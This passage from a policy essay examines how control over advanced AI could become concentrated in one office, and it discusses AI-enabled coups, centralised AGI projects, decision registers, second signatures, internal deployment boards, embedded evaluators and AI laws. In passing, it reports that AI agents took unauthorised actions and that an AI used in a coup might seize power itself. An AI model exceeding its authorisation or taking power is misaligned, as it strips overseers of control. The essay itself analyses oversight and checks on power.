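**AI could do the work of the people who might refuse.** This requires systems more capable than people at a very wide range of tasks. Soldiers, police and power-plant workers also do physical work, which may be harder to automate than research. This objection seems good for the next few years but weaker over time, because a leader would only have to replace the people whose refusal could stop the plan.

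It is far from certain that the AI would obey the leader, since OpenAI's agents did things in July 2026 that nobody had authorised. A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* thinks this makes a coup attempt more dangerous, because the person staging it would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it, which might let the AI take power for itself. That risk might deter a cautious leader, but it gives everyone else little protection from a reckless one.

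**Nobody else could detect or resist the attempt in time.** Competing developers, auditors and armed forces might have comparable AI and expose or defeat the plan. This objection is weaker if one office controls the best model and also chooses who may inspect it, because the others may then have neither the evidence to expose the plan nor the means to defeat it.

If the last three claims each have even odds and are independent, the chance that all three are true is one in eight. That estimate leaves out whether a leader would actually try. The odds are only illustrative, and the claims are probably linked, since a leader with a large technical advantage could also hide it more easily. Still, a moderate probability would justify serious precautions, because the outcome might be permanent.

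Besides who can approve a release, an investigator should find out who can change a model's training, who can give orders to the copies that run inside the company, and who can read the logs of those orders. One office that holds all three of these rights could misuse a model without releasing anything, so the right to approve a release may not be the most important one for this danger.

### One government project or several

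The same arguments appear in a dispute over whether the United States should combine its most advanced AI work in one project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs as well as or better than people at all cognitive tasks.

Davidson and Hadshar examine the question in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024). Their tentative answer is no, mainly because a single project would concentrate power, but they are more confident that nobody should be sure either way. They compare the two arrangements on three points:

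- **Racing.** Merging the American projects would reduce competition among them. It might also lead China to speed up, and competition can encourage safety as well as haste.
- **Security.** Thieves would have fewer places to attack and the government could protect them better. A single project would also be a more tempting target.
- **Power.** No western rival would have similar technology or the expertise to expose abuses, and outsiders would have less access to the best AI. The project would also be closer to the president.

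A commenter on the essay made a different case for centralising, comparing building a powerful AI to drawing a ball from an urn of safe and dangerous balls. If one dangerous AI can do more harm than a safe one can prevent, the commenter argued, the world should build as few powerful AIs as possible. If each project has a 20% chance of building a dangerous system, five independent projects have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of building at least one.

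Davidson replied that one good project might protect the rest by finding and sharing a reliable way to make AI safe, or by producing evidence of danger that everybody would have to take seriously. If each project independently has a 40% chance of finding such a method, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 92%.

Both calculations exaggerate the effect of having five projects, because companies copy each other's methods and would often succeed or fail together. Davidson and the commenter disagree about whether one project's success can undo another's failure. Davidson thinks it usually can now, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons of mass destruction. The commenter doubts that companies would give competitors such valuable research. Davidson's reply seems more convincing for today's systems, where other developers have time to learn from a failure, than for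 a system whose first failure could be irreversible.

The commenter and Davidson also use "centralised" differently. The commenter would count strict government control over who trains which model as centralised, while Davidson means that only one project trains the most capable models. The difference matters for decision rights because one agency could approve each training run while several companies still propose and build models, which would concentrate approval but not the other steps. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, requiring the agency's approval adds a reviewer in series without closing any of the companies.

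A single project could likewise have more than one decider. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether to centralise, but proposes that any such project have a board with legal authority to refuse new training runs. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such checks would survive once the project became very powerful. A board inside the government might depend on the president it is supposed to restrain, whereas a competitor doesn't need the project's permission to exist. That seems a good reason to prefer several regulated projects for now, unless somebody can explain how the board would enforce a refusal.

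### Telling tolerable from dangerous concentration

Four questions help with a particular case: whether anyone can reverse the decision, whether the power is temporary, whether it leaves a record, and whether somebody else can stop its holder. The answers differ considerably among three powers that exist or have recently existed:

| Question | OpenAI teams pausing a research run | Commerce Secretary's June 2026 letter | OpenAI's chief executive releasing a model without the advisory group |
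|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone reverse it? | Yes, by restarting the run | Yes; the secretary lifted the controls within three weeks | Partly; nobody can recall downloaded files or undo harm already done |
| Is the power temporary? | No, but each use covers one run | No; the letter had no end date | No; it isn't limited to emergencies |
| Is there a record? | Probably an alert and a log | Yes, but the department didn't publish it | Perhaps none of the safety argument |
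| Can someone else stop it? | Unclear; no named post decides on a restart | The president and the courts | The board and the nonprofit's safety committee, if they learn in time |

The pause looks tolerable even if one engineer orders it, because a mistaken pause usually only causes a delay. A release without the advisory group needs much stronger safeguards. The Commerce letter falls between these two cases, because the secretary could undo it quickly but its legal basis remains uncertain.

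Reversibility depends on how soon someone notices a mistake. Being able to withdraw a model in minutes helps little if the company takes three months to discover the problem.

Time limits on emergency powers need someone to enforce them. Hamilton cited the dictators of ancient Rome, who took sole command in emergencies and normally served for no more than six months. The limit worked for centuries, until Sulla took the office without a fixed term. Julius Caesar later held it for life. An emergency power over AI should therefore expire unless a separate body renews it, and the holder of that power should not control who sits on that body.

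If a decision is recorded before its outcome is known, others can judge it on what the decider knew at the time. The record also discourages some abuses, but only if the decider can't alter it and somebody with the power to respond will read it.

Whether someone else can stop the decider probably matters most, because the other protections depend on it. An investigator should look for a person who already has the power to refuse, would learn of the decision in time, and could keep their job after refusing. If an AI system would carry out the refusal, the investigator also needs to know whose instructions it follows when that person and the decider disagree.

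## Arrangements that stop one office from deciding alone

Publication is the weakest remedy for concentrated decision rights, but it is the easiest to start because a company can do it alone. Checks inside the company are stronger, and outsiders with legal powers are stronger still, but they cause more delay and create new offices that somebody could capture.

### Publishing who decides

Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to state publicly who can stop a model. They accept an answer only if it names a person rather than a committee or job title, gives a date and a number that somebody else can measure, and identifies a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never used or tested a stop can still pass by admitting it. This exception is sensible because the company would otherwise have a reason to stage a stop.

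Under one proposal, companies would publish three things, one of which is a **decision register**, a log of each important decision written before anyone acts on it. Each entry records who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. Staff add the outcome later. The public sees a summary. The objectors' names stay with an outside supervisor so that junior staff can object safely, but anyone who overrides a warning is named.

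The register also covers decisions made long before a release, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. The people handling the July outage could have learned about the agents' message board from an entry for 27 June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a hacking test could continue.

A **governance map** lists who holds each power, who can override them, and which body must be told of an override. It makes quiet changes in posts and reporting lines visible. Maps from June and August 2026 would have shown that OpenAI had put its safety department under an executive who also ran research. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge one drawback: a map also shows outsiders whom to pressure.

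The **two clocks** record how long a model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They are meant to expose deadline pressure. Suppose a company finishes a model every 45 days and its only review team needs 60 days to check each one. After 360 days, the company has built eight models. The team has checked five, is working on the sixth, and has two waiting.

Rosenbacke and colleagues don't treat any ratio of building time to review time as safe, since a long review can be poor and a short one excellent. They want each company to publish in advance what reviewers must finish before the next step can begin. A company could still cheat by starting to count building time late or by defining a "finished" review too narrowly.

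Staff can defeat the purpose of the register just as easily, by recording an objection after the decision and making it look as though someone considered it. An outsider can check for this by choosing events known from other sources, such as the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, and looking for an entry that predates them. The company could also publish a digital fingerprint of the register every week, which would expose later edits. The most useful number is probably how many decisions changed after an objection. If staff objected to ten decisions out of forty and none changed, the objections may have been weak or may have been ignored.

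Naming one person also has a drawback. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people who face too much personal blame choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. The researchers therefore propose judging a decision by the evidence and warnings available at the time rather than by its outcome.

The paper draws on theories of delegation, regulation and organisations, but concedes that none of these "establishes that the proposed measures will work". Its fifty historical examples, from referees to bank supervisors, illustrate the measures but are not evidence for them. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may gain if companies adopt it. The lack of proof seems a weak objection to publishing a register, which costs little, but a more serious one to giving an outsider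 the power to stop a company's work.

### A second signature and written reasons

Requiring a second person to approve a release prevents one executive from approving it alone, and Anthropic's policy already appears to require this. To stay independent, the second approver needs the right to order tests directly from the testers, and only the board should be able to remove her.

Requiring a second signature can delay decisions. A company can reduce the delay by requiring two people to release a model but only one to stop it, and by giving the second signatory a deadline of, say, five working days. If she misses the deadline, the decision should go to the board. Letting the release go ahead would reward anyone who sends her the papers late, while treating her silence as a refusal would let her block a release without giving a reason.

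Requiring two signatures can also make responsibility less clear, since each person may assume the other checked carefully. Having them sign different statements helps. The head of testing could certify that the tests covered the listed dangers and that the report describes the results accurately. The chief executive could certify that the remaining risk is worth taking. If the model causes harm, investigators can tell which statement was wrong.

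A head of testing might also use her veto to win a larger budget or to hurt a rival executive. Requiring her to give written safety reasons for a veto makes this harder, especially if the board can overrule her and must give its own reasons in writing. An investigator could compare her refusals across product teams. If she repeatedly rejects one team's evidence and accepts similar evidence from another, she should have to explain the difference.

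Written reasons are useful only if they are written before the decision. The Pentagon may have written its reasons for labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk after it had already decided to do so. Inside a company, the dates in a document's editing history would show whether this had happened. An internal auditor could also test the second signatory by sending her a report with a known gap and seeing whether she signs it.

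### Protecting people who object

Protection for dissent addresses the problem of staff withholding objections because they fear the consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues take Toyota's "andon cord" as a model. Any worker can pull the cord to stop the production line, and nobody may punish them for it.

AI companies offer something weaker. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists retaliation as misconduct that staff can report, along with violations of AI safety law and "intentional" violations of the company's safety policies. That list doesn't clearly cover a researcher's concern that a lawful, properly approved release is dangerous, or a report that a colleague broke a safety rule by accident. The policy helps by also inviting staff to report other concerns, but an investigator should check whether its ban on retaliation covers those reports.

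A company can get round a ban on retaliating against critics by citing another reason for dismissing them, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether that reason is genuine. The dispute over the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026 is an example. Someone outside the employee's chain of command could review the dismissal of anyone who had recently raised a safety concern. A company could also compare, over several years, how people who objected fared with how similar colleagues who didn't object fared.

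### A board for models used inside the company

Many of these arrangements apply to releases, but a company can use a powerful model internally for months before customers see it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, propose a separate check on internal use. They wrote the paper for Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers.

One proposal has an Internal Deployment Team of employees test the model, apply restrictions and write a technical report. An independent Internal Deployment Overseeing Board reads the report and makes the final decision on whether the company may use the model. If the board approves, it also writes the policy on which employees can use the model and for what purposes. The policy can also cover other AI systems that use the model.

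The board could consist of outside experts chosen by the company. For models that raise national security concerns, it could consist of officials from selected government agencies. Stix and colleagues prefer outsiders to employees because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest. Their scheme covers only the most advanced systems, and restrictions apply only when tests reveal specified dangers, so the board wouldn't delay every small update.

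The board's weak point is that it relies on a report by the company's own staff for information. If its members can't judge the technical evidence, the staff could gain real authority over the board's decisions. The board may ask outside experts for help when it is uncertain, but a misleading report can leave members confident, so that they see no reason to ask. Members should therefore be able to question the testers and commission their own tests.

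Stix and colleagues also warn that an external board may fail if others can disband or overrule it, and cite OpenAI's former board. A board of government officials would be harder for the company to remove. But if the president could dismiss all its members, the final say over internal use might move from the chief executive to the president. An auditor can check whether either kind of board works by comparing the usage policy with the access logs and looking for models that staff used before the board decided.

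### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Without such evaluators, directors, officials and the public depend on what a company chooses to tell them.

*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, carried a Reuters report, based on two unnamed people, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

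#### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

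Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR is free to criticise publicly. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish.

The early results show how much redactions can matter. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable. METR could disclose which conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but readers still have to trust its judgment of that evidence, which is better than relying on Anthropic's judgment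 alone.

#### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The agreements are narrower than Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes a six-week project, starting in early December, in which OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce calls this access "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

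Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contact the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026). This requirement would discourage private conversations in which an employee might explain who really made a decision.

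Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told the station that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls well short of Altman's pledge, and he is right, judging by the published terms.

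Under a more promising term, Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce can also take disputes about access directly to the committee. It cannot stop anything itself, but it can inform directors who can, without relying on the chief executive to pass the information on.

#### Who pays, appoints and dismisses

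The comparison below adds the supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose.

| Outside check | Who pays | Who chooses the people | Who can end the work | Can it halt anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, Accenture's AI business, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic chose the firm | Presumably Anthropic | No evident power |
| METR at Anthropic | Apparently METR's own funders | METR's staff, at Anthropic's invitation | Presumably Anthropic or METR | No |
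| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval | The pilot ends after six weeks | No |
| Proposed supervisor | A fund that several companies pay into | Not clearly settled | Not the company | Yes, for listed actions |

Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its evaluator directly (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, which makes it less exposed to financial pressure. But a company can also pressure an evaluator it doesn't pay, because an evaluator that needs access for its next report has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

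The best test of these programmes will come when an evaluator reaches a damaging conclusion. Until then, outsiders can look at how many requests for access a company refuses and how often redactions affect the findings. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. A record of which evaluators the companies invite back would also help.

### A supervisor who can halt work

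Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an evaluator becomes a supervisor only if it has independent funding and the authority to stop specified actions. They list starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability level, and letting AI agents operate outside an isolated test environment. The supervisor would first raise a concern with a named senior person at the company, then its board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

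This would address the problem of an executive who hears every warning and goes ahead anyway. The supervisor couldn't start or release anything, so its power would be less dangerous than a chief executive's, but a mistaken stop might still delay useful work for months. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend, with a fast right of appeal.

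A competitor might also lobby the supervisor to block a rival's model. Rosenbacke and colleagues would cap each contribution to the independent body at 20% of its funding, to limit any one funder's influence. That requires at least five contributors, which may be hard to find with so few leading companies, though large investors could also pay. Publishing the evidence for each stop would help more, because other companies could see whether the supervisor applied the same standard to everyone.

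The proposal is weakest on appointments. Members of the independent body would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one of them. This protects them from the companies, but the proposal doesn't clearly settle who chooses the original members or who appoints the supervisor inside each company. If the companies make both choices together, they could pick people who will never use the power.

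Companies could create such a supervisor by contract, without a new law, but a company facing a costly stop might withdraw. A company that signed alone would also be at a competitive disadvantage. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that the binding stops take effect only after enough companies have signed.

Supervisors with strong powers may also fail to use them. The Swiss regulator FINMA worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023. Supervisors should therefore keep a written record of decisions not to act as well as decisions to act. Unannounced drills would test whether the stop works. OpenAI's 35-second switch suggests that the technical part can be fast, but it is less clear how long a company would take to obey an outsider who told it to use the switch.

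### What the law requires

Laws matter most where control shifts through changes to the rules, because a company can rewrite its own safety framework. The main measures differ in what they require and whether anyone can enforce them.

| Measure | Responsibility inside the company | Outside checks | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Describe the internal governance that puts the safety framework into practice | Describe any use of outside assessors; no compulsory audit | State attorney general |
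| EU Code of Practice | Divide oversight, management, monitoring and assurance among suitable people or bodies | Outside evaluators test models, with exceptions | The code is voluntary; the Commission enforces the AI Act behind it |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Make senior staff responsible for compliance | No compulsory audit | State attorney general |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls and a board committee | An external auditor | None |

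SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to follow its own published framework. The law doesn't specify who should approve a model, but if a developer's framework requires two people to approve a release, skipping one of them could break the law. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks that are hard to violate.

The EU's code, published by the Commission in July 2025, is the most specific about separating roles. Companies can meet its standard by giving oversight to a board committee or another independent body, and monitoring to an executive who doesn't also run the business activities that create the risk, such as research. Meta refused to sign the code, but OpenAI signed it. OpenAI has an executive in charge of both research and safety. She wouldn't fit the monitoring role, though the company may have given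 it to someone else. An investigator would need to ask who holds it.

An early draft of New York's RAISE Act required an outside audit, but legislators removed that requirement. Amendments after the act passed moved its text closer to California's, so the duty on senior staff may not be in the version that takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also needs to be read closely, particularly on whether an outsider must carry out any audit and who may choose the auditor.

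Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These commitments go further than SB 53 on audit, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Its practical effect so far is that OpenAI cites it as a reason for its embedded assessments, and Anthropic mentions it when explaining its own programme.

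A company could defeat the accord's purpose without openly breaking it, by hiring an auditor to check minor controls or creating a committee that only receives reports. The important details are whether the committee can halt a release, whether the auditor reports to it directly, and whether the chief executive can dismiss either. If a large developer wrote those details into its California safety framework, the state's attorney general could probably enforce them.

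### When the agency itself is captured

A law can concentrate power if one agency alone decides whether to enforce it. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that legislators should plan for an administration that doesn't want to enforce their laws, and gives the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as an example. The bipartisan bill would protect workers who reasonably believe they are reporting an AI security weakness, a violation of federal law or a failure to deal with a serious public danger.

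Suppose a company dismisses an engineer for reporting such a danger, and she complains to the Department of Labor on 1 March. If the department hasn't issued a final decision by 28 August, 180 days later, she can take her case to a federal court. An unfriendly official could delay her case but couldn't block it indefinitely. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 has a similar 180-day rule for employees who report fraud at public companies.

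As Asterisk acknowledges, a hostile department could get round the rule by rushing out a badly reasoned rejection before the deadline. That would still put the department's position on record, where others could examine it. The engineer might still spend half a year without a salary, and winning her case wouldn't by itself stop the model she had warned about.

The same arrangement would suit other offices that can block a decision by doing nothing. For example, if an agency failed to rule on a safety complaint within 60 days, a court or state official could take over. This would add cost and might produce conflicting rulings. Asterisk accepts that spreading authority can slow good policy, but argues that it is safer than letting one administration decide which AI risks matter.

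Congress would also need its own technical advisers to tell whether an agency was doing its job. The Office of Technology Assessment filled this role from 1972 until 1995, and an article in Asterisk proposes reviving it. Congress closed the office by ending its funding but never repealed the law that created it. Any new watchdog's budget therefore needs as much protection as its legal powers.
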